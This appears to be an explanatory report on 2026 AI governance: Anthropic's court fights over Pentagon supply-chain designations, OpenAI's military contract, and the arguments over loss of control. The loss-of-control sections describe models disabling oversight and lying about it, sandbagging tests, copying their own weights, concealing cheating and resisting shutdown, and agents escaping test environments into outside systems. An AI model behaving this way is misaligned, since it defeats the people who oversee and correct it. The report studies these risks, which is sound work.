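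These are good reasons for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from somebody else. Anthropic itself offered to help with the switch, and said it had never objected to a particular military operation. When a limit is agreed before the sale, commanders at least know what they cannot count on. But these reasons do not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor could not use it for unrelated work. The argument also depends on the law already permitting and forbidding the right uses. A "lawful" use has democratic authority only if an elected legislature has thought about it, and Congress has yet to consider many of the uses that AI makes possible.

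### Two rulings under two statutes

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws. Challenges to the two designations go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. It challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a military procurement law, before Judge Lin in California. It challenged the one under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

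Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March, and the government appealed on 2 April (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). In August she gave final judgment for Anthropic, mainly on First Amendment grounds. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish people for protected speech. A company that claims retaliation must show that it engaged in such speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then has to prove that it would have done the same without the speech.

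Much of the evidence on motive came from Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The usage limits had been in place for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had called them a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public. Lin also found that the government had not acted as if it really feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to keep supplying the military, Michael had kept negotiating after the designation, and in April the White House discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos.

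The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also ruled that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government excluded it. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, for instance by planting a harmful function in it. Judge Lin read this as covering covert acts, not an open disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped safeguards in the statute and its own regulations. Its records contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

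The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that Lin made her injunction permanent and refused the government even a short delay. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, and she did not give Anthropic a right to sell to the military on its own terms.

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The order, published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), attributes the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing financial harm to "a single private company" against judicial interference in military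 purchasing "during an active military conflict".

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Section 4713 covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate", at the end of such a list, implies bad intent. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority instead gave the word its neutral sense of operating or controlling something, so the decision depended on Anthropic's actions, regardless of its motives.

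By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. They agreed that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech, but found "no causal connection" between those statements and the designation.

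| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| Does the law require malice? | Yes, it concerns covert, hostile acts | No, the ability to manipulate the product is enough |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes, since the government showed no urgency | No, since the Iran war made the matter urgent |
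| Result | The designation is void | The designation stands |

The wording of the statutes can explain why the courts disagreed about malice, but not why they disagreed about motive, since Hegseth made both decisions in the same week and in the same dispute. Lin's account better fits the timing, and it is consistent with the Pentagon's own memo, in which the department complains about the press. The majority's account also has some support, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and the Pentagon moved against it only after the company refused the contract terms.

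The majority's reading of the statute is harder to defend, because every lab trains its own models and supplies new versions. If that is enough to make a company a risk, the defense secretary could designate any lab. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would be a supply chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

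Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, ideally before all its judges. In a supporting brief, 17 former national security officials warned that labs cannot keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the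 executive.

By early October, before the case was over, the Pentagon had said that it no longer used Anthropic's products and had removed them from Maven, its targeting system. Anthropic puts its lost business at billions of dollars, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Neither court questioned the Pentagon's freedom to buy from another supplier. A lab can therefore decide what it will sell but not what the military does, and other labs now know how much business a refusal may cost them.

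### What OpenAI's contract says

Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman later said the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy." The terms OpenAI published allow the military to use its models for all lawful purposes, with some limits. One limit is that the military may not use them to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control."

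The last part of that clause lets the Pentagon relax a limit on itself by changing its own policy. Suppose Pentagon policy requires a person to control each strike by a drone that chooses its own targets. The contract then forbids the military to let the model direct the drone alone. If the Pentagon repeals the policy, and no law or regulation has the same requirement, the contract allows the military to do so, with no change to its wording.

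The clause may not prohibit much even now. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires only "appropriate" human judgment, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it never "requires human control" in the contract's sense. In June, Trump ordered an update to the directive, which made the question more pressing.

OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not weaken the limits. The published terms also cite the directive by date, January 2023. If courts read the contract this way, it protects against looser rules later but also keeps any gaps in the 2023 directive. Tillipman objects that outsiders cannot judge how well this protection works without the full agreement, which is not public.

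After a public backlash, Altman announced an addendum on surveillance on 2 March. It states that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals." The opening words could reinforce the ban or limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman thinks the structure of the agreement favours the narrower reading of the ban, under which the Pentagon is the first to interpret what the law allows.

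The word "intentionally" creates another gap. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign smuggling network, and the answer includes the names and movements of 300 Americans who phoned its members. The analyst did not set out to watch Americans, so the military could say it had respected the ban, even though it now has files on 300 of them. The addendum adds that the ban covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. This addresses one of Amodei's main concerns, but only where the tracking is deliberate. OpenAI says the Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

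OpenAI relies less on these words than on what it calls its safety stack. The model runs only in the cloud, where OpenAI controls access and can monitor use, so the military cannot install it on a drone that has to work without a connection. OpenAI also runs classifiers, programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and can update them. OpenAI staff with security clearances are involved as well.

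A classifier can prevent harm by blocking a request, whereas a contract clause only gives the company grounds for complaint afterwards. On paper, the safety stack gives OpenAI more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. It also looks more like the veto Hegseth objected to, because OpenAI could block a request in the middle of an operation. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if the safety stack blocked a lawful use. Hegseth's memo suggests the Pentagon would expect the use to go ahead.

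Altman's remarks do not suggest that he would fight over the point. He told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to tolerate the safety stack even if it "annoys them", and he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. OpenAI therefore has technical control only as long as the Pentagon prefers its models to those of a less demanding supplier. That control also does not prevent uses that OpenAI permits, such as drafting a list of targets for an officer to approve.

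### Regulation by contract

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls this way of setting rules "regulation by contract." She objects that contracts are a poor place to decide questions about surveillance and lethal force, whatever the merits of a particular clause. Legislators debate statutes in public, and statutes apply to everyone, but a contract binds only the parties that sign it. The military can therefore face one set of limits with OpenAI and another with Google, and the public may not see either.

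Enforcement usually comes too late to prevent harm. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that thinks the government has broken the terms generally has to keep working and seek compensation afterwards, which does not help a person the military has already watched or killed. Many of the AI deals also appear to be "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type of contract outside the main procurement rules. These include a procedure for settling disputes only if the parties wrote one in.

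A lab may not have a contract with the user it wants to restrain. Claude reached classified networks because the contractor Palantir had built it into Maven, so some of Anthropic's rights depended on its agreement with Palantir. Ending an agreement is also a crude remedy, because it withdraws the model from every use and cannot undo the one in dispute. It might also be impossible in practice. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until it had a replacement.

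Contracts have advantages. A lab knows where its model fails and can write a restriction for that weakness long before a legislature learns of it. OpenAI improved its surveillance terms within days, and Congress seldom acts that quickly. But OpenAI obtained those changes after users and employees protested, and the Pentagon could agree to them without giving up much. A supplier has far less leverage when the buyer is the only large military customer in the country and can choose other labs.

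The government is also making its preferred terms standard. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing requests because of a contractor's "discretionary policies". If every supplier had to accept this clause, there would be little left to negotiate, and the executive would be making a general rule about AI without the vote and public debate that a statute needs.

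### What legislatures and treaties say

Under "any lawful use" terms, the law is the only limit on how the military uses a model. The Constitution, surveillance statutes and the law of war bind the US military whether or not a contract mentions them. Congress has mostly demanded information about military AI. The defence authorization act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It also states as US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires human action. None of these provisions bans a conventional weapon or sets a minimum level of human control over one.

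Legislators have proposed stricter rules. A 2023 bill would bar the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon through an AI system without meaningful human control. Arms Control Today reported that a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, but rules approved in committee aren't binding until both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law. Another Senate bill covers incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

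The European Union has the most comprehensive AI statute of any large jurisdiction, but its AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private company. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the legislators considered international law a better framework for weapons. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use for these purposes, a lab that also sells a general-purpose model to European businesses must still meet the act's requirements for that model. Those requirements may make the model safer before an army gets it, but they do not govern what the army may do with it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI also excludes national defence.

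The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under a 1980 convention that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons. The group of government experts that agreed on a characterisation of autonomous weapons in September did so after years of work. Its work was due to go to the convention's review conference in November, where governments could decide whether to negotiate binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a decision that almost all the others support. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and three, including Russia, voted against it. The United States joined the countries voting against a similar resolution the following year.

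Even a successful conference could not have produced binding rules quickly. A new protocol to the convention takes effect six months after twenty countries have accepted it, so no protocol adopted in November 2026 could bind anybody before May 2027. In 1995 the convention's members did ban lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used them widely, and the ban took effect in 1998. But blinding lasers had little military value compared with autonomous weapons, which armies already regard as central to future wars. Countries that want a ban could also negotiate a treaty among themselves, as they did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty.

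### Binding the customer

The Pentagon buys AI from companies and wants fewer restrictions on its use than they do. If it writes the rules for its own use of AI, it is regulating itself, and the objections to self-regulation by labs apply to it too. It can change a directive or waive it in an urgent case, much as Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles. For government regulation to restrain military use, legislatures have to pass laws that bind the executive, and courts have to enforce them.

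Congress has strong power over how the military uses a model, because it can forbid spending on a particular use. The defence authorization act is the obvious place for such a rule, since Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. But a president can veto a law that restrains him, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers, which requires many members of his own party to vote against him. Congress did this in January 2021, when it overrode Trump's veto of the defence act.

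Courts can act only when somebody brings a case. Anthropic could sue because the government had openly cut off its business. People usually do not know when a model has secretly compiled their data. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. People harmed by the US military abroad face even greater obstacles. Judges also tend to defer to the executive in wartime, as the D.C. Circuit did.

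Defenders of executive discretion can fairly argue that legislators know less than commanders about what a war requires, and that a rigid statute may get soldiers killed. A law could therefore permit exceptions in an emergency if the Pentagon promptly reports them to Congress. Commanders would remain free to act, but officials could not make exceptions routine without Congress knowing.

The United States has tried something similar with surveillance. After a Senate inquiry found that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans for political reasons, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which requires the government to get orders from a special court for certain kinds of surveillance inside the country. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration bypassed the court for years, and the public learned of it only when the New York Times reported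 it in 2005. The government could secretly bypass a statute on military AI too, so the statute would need independent inspectors with access to classified records of how the military uses the models.

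## What loss of control means and the argument that it could happen

People in the dispute over military use assume that a model does roughly what its user tells it, and they argue about who may give which orders. Under loss of control, models would no longer reliably follow anyone's orders.

### Definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by international experts, describes loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control "either extremely costly or impossible". The second condition excludes most incidents so far. For example, a system that nobody controls for an afternoon does not qualify if an engineer can then switch it off.

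The labs define loss of control more broadly because their definitions have to tell staff when to add safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers even a temporary inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That includes a model that evades its developer's controls, or that does something on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a level of capability instead of describing an outcome. A model reaches that level when it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". According to the notes in *Autonomy Threat Models*, Anthropic's policy concerns systems with extensive access to sensitive assets that could plausibly act in ways that irreversibly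 raise the odds of a later catastrophe. That wording would cover damage that nobody noticed for years.

These differences affect what people count as a warning. The July breach of Hugging Face fits OpenAI's wording, since the agents evaded their developer's controls, but not the Safety Report's, since OpenAI could still stop them. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader than either and includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, this covers a customer service chatbot that starts giving cooking advice.

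Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, collected such definitions and worried that loose ones would lead people to raise false alarms. They propose three degrees, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example. The Safety Report's definition starts inside the bounded category, because it includes cases where people could regain control, but only at extreme cost. Rejecting the possibility of extinction therefore doesn't rule out loss of control as the report defines it.

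### Near relatives

Several other failures resemble loss of control. Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to order equipment and balance supply and demand on its grid.

- **Software accident.** A programmer confuses kilowatts with megawatts, and the agent orders a thousand times too much capacity. The company cancels the order and corrects the code.
- **Containment failure.** The company tells the agent to practise on a copy of the grid's controls. The agent finds a password in an old file and changes settings on the real grid. Operators notice and cut off its access within an hour.
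- **Misuse.** A thief logs in with a manager's stolen password and tells the agent to pay false invoices. The agent is under control, but the wrong person controls it.
- **Gradual handover.** Over ten years the company gives the agent one decision after another, until few employees know how to run the grid by hand. Managers could still take the decisions back by retraining their staff.
- **Loss of control.** The agent has copied itself to rented computers in several countries, pays for them by trading electricity and restores any copy that the company deletes. The company could cut off its income only by blacking out the region for months.

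One kind of event can turn into another. A containment failure may be the first stage of something people cannot reverse, and a person who releases an agent with orders to resist shutdown may later be unable to recall it. A gradual handover becomes loss of control when taking the decisions back would do more damage than the company, or a whole society, could bear. The Safety Report calls this passive loss of control and distinguishes it from the active kind, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that loss of control will more likely emerge gradually than all at once. If so, people would have more time to react, but there might never be a clear moment to raise the alarm.

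### The argument

The argument for taking active loss of control seriously has three premises, which match the three factors in the Safety Report.

1. A future AI system will be able to evade correction.
2. It will have a tendency to do so.
3. Its surroundings will give it the opportunity.

Therefore people could lose control of it.

The argument needs all three premises, so refuting any one of them defeats it. The premises are not independent, because companies want to give the most access to the most capable systems. Multiplying their individual probabilities can therefore give the wrong result. If each premise is given a chance of one in ten, multiplying gives one in a thousand. But if the third premise has a chance of nine in ten once the first two are true, the result is nine in a thousand.

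### The ability to evade correction

To escape correction, a system would have to understand its own situation, conceal what it was doing, carry out a long plan despite setbacks and keep running while people tried to stop it. Researchers have seen early forms of these abilities in laboratories. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In one study, researchers presented code and weights (the numbers set during training) to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers.

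The Safety Report concluded in February that such attempts usually failed in basic ways or were easy to detect, and that no system could combine these abilities over long periods in the real world. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers. Part of this judgment was out of date five months later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They did not, however, keep themselves running against OpenAI's wishes.

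Sceptics answer that the experimenters' instructions encouraged the behaviour. Telling a model to do something "at all costs" almost gives it permission to disable whatever is in its way. Copying files to an unguarded server is also weak evidence about whether a model could survive while its developer, cloud companies and the police were all looking for it with AI tools of their own. These are good objections to treating the experiments as forecasts, but weaker reasons to expect that models will never be able to evade such a search, because labs can't simply leave that ability out. Customers pay for agents that work for days without help, get around obstacles and find flaws in software, and an agent that can do those things has much of the ability it would need to evade a search.

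Tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI describes three tiers of risk, which it calls exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. In the second, a model can reliably evade detection across many kinds of evaluation. In the third, people who monitor the model and its written reasoning can no longer rule out that it is evading them. At that point a clean test result would be weak evidence of good behaviour, so the second premise would become harder to check just as the first became true.

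### The tendency to evade correction

In reward hacking, a model finds a shortcut that scores well without doing what its developers wanted, such as tampering with a program's tests instead of repairing the program. Suppose an attempted repair passes the tests half the time, tampering always passes, and the model at first tampers in 1% of attempts. In a simplified picture of training, each round makes a behaviour more common in proportion to its average score, so the ratio of tampering to attempted repairs doubles every round. After seven rounds, tampering is more common.

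Developers can penalise the tampering they catch, but the behaviour with the highest score may then be tampering they don't catch. Early attempts to fix the problem through training have reduced it but not eliminated it, and the Safety Report notes that penalties can produce models whose outputs evade monitoring. Human graders have the same weakness as automatic tests. In one experiment, training a model on human feedback made it better at convincing people that its answers were right, but did not make the answers more accurate.

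A model can also learn the wrong goal when its training is scored correctly. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always putting the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Getting the coin and going to that place had earned the same score throughout training, so the researchers could not have told from the scores which goal the agent had learned.

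The argument that a model would resist being switched off is that staying on helps with almost any goal. If an agent has 100 deliveries left to schedule and a one-in-ten chance of being shut down before it starts, it expects to lose ten of them. If preventing the shutdown takes as long as scheduling one delivery, an agent that maximises deliveries will prevent it, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. The same reasoning applies to acquiring money, computing power and copies of itself, which also help with most goals.

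The best recent evidence comes from OpenAI, which published six reports of misaligned behaviour in its models on 16 September. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the models had hidden mistakes from users and inserted instructions for future versions of themselves. During training, an unreleased model passed on unauthorised instructions to ignore OpenAI and conceal cheating. OpenAI cautioned that the reports describe individual cases and do not show how often such behaviour occurs. Six cases among an enormous number of tasks could mean that the problem is very rare, or that it is common but rarely found.

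The strongest objection is that reward hacking and resistance to correction are different things. A model that tampers with tests has learned to score points, and it may have no aim that lasts beyond the task. The delivery example assumes an agent that maximises one quantity over a long period and takes its own shutdown into account. Developers can train models to stop when told to, as they can train any other behaviour, and today's agents routinely stop on request. Some apparent resistance may also be a model continuing a story, since its training data contain plenty of fiction about rebellious machines.

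Those who accept the premise reply that labs are moving towards the kind of agent in the example. Longer tasks reward a model for persisting when it meets an obstacle, and a person with an off switch can be an obstacle. They add that a model's behaviour matters more than whether it resembles a character in a novel. Still, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that training sometimes produces concealment and rule-breaking. The Safety Report finds too little evidence to determine whether and how these tendencies would lead to loss of control.

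### The opportunity

A model that ran on a sealed computer and only printed text for a careful reader would have few ways to cause trouble. The Safety Report lists three features of a system's surroundings that raise the risk: the importance of the systems it interacts with, the channels through which it can affect the world, and the actions it has permission to take. An agent that manages a lab's own computers scores much higher on all three than a chatbot that answers questions about train times.

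Even rare behaviour matters when a lab can run the same model in thousands of places at once. If one task in 100,000 led to an attempt to get around controls, and the lab ran ten million tasks a day, there would be 100 attempts every day. The copies also share their flaws. A dishonest accountant at a large company probably has honest colleagues who may report the fraud, but copies of one model may all fail in the same situation, including the copy assigned to check the others.

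However, people decide how much access to give an agent, and the argument is most open to attack on this point. They can give the agent only the permissions its task requires, a rule that security engineers call least privilege. Stix and colleagues recommend starting there because a company can restrict permissions today without first settling what a model is capable of or inclined to do. Banks likewise can't know every employee's intentions, so they limit what each one can do alone with other people's money.

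The usual reply is that restrictions cost money. An agent that has to ask before every payment saves its owner less time than one that doesn't, so a company whose rivals have loosened their restrictions will want to loosen its own. Stix and colleagues expect society to eventually give advanced systems so much access that a single failure could cause loss of control. They add that an ordinary malfunction could be enough, even without misalignment. They conclude that society is highly likely to face such a threat eventually. But they give neither a date nor a probability, and almost anything possible becomes likely over a long enough time, so their argument is a better reason to prepare than to expect a crisis soon.

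### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement could strengthen all three premises. If AI models build more capable successors, abilities may rise between safety tests. Fewer people would read the code and experiments that go into a new model, so a flaw in one generation could pass unnoticed into the next. The models doing the research would also need wide access to the lab's computers. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". OpenAI fears that people would lose practical control over how AI develops because they could not keep up with it. This could happen even if no model tried to escape.

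Google sets two thresholds for how much a model contributes to AI development. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Anthropic (2026) has described its own threshold as AI doubling the rate of progress.

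Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Yet it has found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. These findings can both be true if the rest of the work limits the overall pace. Suppose that research consists of steps that must follow one another, and that AI makes 26 percent of the work instantaneous. The remaining 74 percent takes as long as before, so the whole process becomes only about 35 percent faster. To double the pace, AI would have to eliminate half of the work. The 26 percent figure is also uncertain, since Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a model that leads a project does not necessarily finish it sooner than a person would.

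In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when recursive self-improvement would keep accelerating without more researchers or computers. They distinguish this from automation, because AI could do all of a lab's research and progress could still slow if new ideas became harder to find. Their basic model contains two feedback loops. In the first, today's algorithms make it easier or harder to discover better ones. In the second, which they call the core loop, better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models discover better algorithms.

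They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. The links in the core loop multiply, and the two loops add up:

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

AI progress accelerates by itself if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes further discovery more than 1 percent faster. To use invented numbers, suppose the improvement makes discovery 0.3 percent faster directly. It also makes models 0.5 percent more capable, and each 1 percent gain in capability makes discovery 0.8 percent faster. The total speedup is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7 percent, so progress continues but its growth rate falls. If capability had twice the effect on discovery, the total would be 1.1 percent and the growth rate would rise. A modest change in one link can therefore decide whether progress accelerates,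 and so can a bottleneck. If experiments have to wait for scarce computers, more capable models add less to discovery, and an acceleration that has begun may stop.

The economists compared the model with reality using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents. This is well short of the threshold, but they find that the effect has been growing and do not rule out that it will cross it soon.

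The 9 percent is a rough estimate based on AI engineers' own reports of how much the tools help them, and such reports can be wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, the evaluation organisation where Cunningham works, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the trial is a reason to want measurements from inside the labs. Cunningham and colleagues ask for several such measurements, including the share of technical advances that AI produces.

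They also point out that AI may get better at optimising AI research without getting much better at the rest of the economy's work. Loss of control would still be a concern, because evasion requires narrow skills such as programming and finding flaws in software. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a second model, which adds the delay between an improvement and its use by researchers. A better AI model has to go through evaluation, training and deployment before it speeds up the next one, and part of the gain may be lost in the process. During a long delay, even a strong feedback loop could look like ordinary progress.

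The argument does not depend on AI systems improving themselves. People could lose control of a system that human engineers built slowly, and fast progress could produce systems that remain easy to correct. Self-improvement matters because it would leave people less time to notice that one of the premises had come true.

### The sceptics

Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory and later left to start his own company, disputes the first premise. He argues that language models learn the patterns of text without acquiring a working model of the physical world, and so cannot plan even as a cat does. In talks he has also argued that errors accumulate over long plans. If a model has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step, it completes 100 steps without an error only about 37 percent of the time, and longer plans almost always fail. He expects human-level AI to need a different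 design, in which a system predicts the consequences of its actions and pursues objectives within built-in limits.

LeCun's arithmetic is based on the assumption that one error ruins everything that follows. But agents can now run a program, see that it fails and try again, which is how they complete tasks with many steps despite frequent mistakes. An agent can also break into a computer network without understanding the world as a cat does. LeCun may still be right that language models will never reach human-level general intelligence, but the first premise doesn't depend on their reaching it. His preferred design would require developers to specify its objectives and limits correctly, and reward hacking shows how hard that is.

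LeCun also argued against the second premise in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They wrote that people want to dominate because evolution favoured social animals that did, and that a machine that did not evolve would have no such drive. This does not answer the argument from the usefulness of continued operation, in which the agent has no drive to dominate and prevents the shutdown only because it needs to keep running to schedule deliveries.

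Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, direct their main argument at the third premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge of them. They separate what a model can do from how quickly organisations start to depend on it. Hospitals and power companies adopt new tools slowly because mistakes are expensive and bring legal penalties. They argue that a system would have to prove itself on small tasks before anybody trusted it with large ones, so people would find out early if it pursued its instructions to a catastrophic extreme. People could also rely on audits, monitoring, fail-safes and least privilege, none of which requires a perfectly aligned model.

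In a guide published later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. That November they wrote an article with several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years. The two sides agreed that alignment is an unsolved problem, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for secret, rapid AI self-improvement inside a lab. They also agreed that an AI able to do nearly everything people do, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology. Much of their remaining disagreement is about how likely that is.

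The comparison with electricity is more convincing for the wider economy than for the labs. A hospital may take ten years to trust an agent, but a lab can give its newest model access to its own computers within days of training it. The July breach happened during a test, before any customer could have rejected the model. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better fail-safes would have prevented the breach, since the test environment was supposed to be closed. That would support their view that the problem is manageable, but it wouldn't show whether the labs will manage it without outside pressure.

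Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models handle unfamiliar situations badly and state falsehoods with confidence, and that larger models of the same kind will not fix this. At a 2023 Senate hearing, where he appeared with Sam Altman, he called for a government agency to oversee AI because companies were connecting unreliable systems to important ones. If he is right, an AI is unlikely to carry out a long plan to escape, and accidents that spread through connected systems are more likely. More reliable models would weaken his case against the first premise, but they would also prevent some of the accidents.

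### Facts and decisions

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Measurements inside the labs could show how much each new model speeds up research. Repeated tests and records of real use could show how often models conceal what they do, and whether better training makes this rarer as they become more capable. LeCun's claim about language models is a prediction that will turn out true or false. Amodei and Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, also disagree about a fact. Amodei thinks careful work can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks even the best current practice is "woefully inadequate" for what the labs are trying to build. He complains that Amodei asserts his view without arguing for it.

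Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same probabilities. Suppose two senators agree that the chance of losing control within ten years is about 1 percent. One wants strict rules, because nuclear regulators act on much smaller chances. The other objects that nuclear engineers calculate those chances from the failure rates of pumps and valves, whereas this 1 percent is a guess, and that a government willing to act on guesses could forbid almost anything. The senators disagree about who bears the burden of proof, which measuring a model would not settle.

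The best reason to act on loss of control before the facts are clear is that it is, by definition, irreversible. Waiting to learn more often makes sense when a mistake can be undone, but here conclusive evidence might arrive too late to use. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that precautions can also be hard to undo. Rules that restrict powerful AI to a few organizations may protect people from rogue systems but leave them dependent on a few companies or on the state. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better at absorbing many kinds of shocks.

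In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought strict legislation premature, because lawmakers did not yet know what form the risks would take and might have written rules that missed them. Anthropic instead supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures. By June 2026 he wanted compulsory outside testing for loss of control and for automated research, although he still wrote that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind" the cyber and biological ones. He was asking lawmakers to act on loss of control before it happened because other dangers from AI had already appeared.

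## What the incidents of 2026 show about control

Until 2026, most of the evidence about whether AI systems could escape human control came from experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour. That year, agents from several labs got out of their test environments and into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests. The attack on Hugging Face in July is the best documented case, because OpenAI published a technical report and let outside investigators read the agents' records.

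### The attack on Hugging Face

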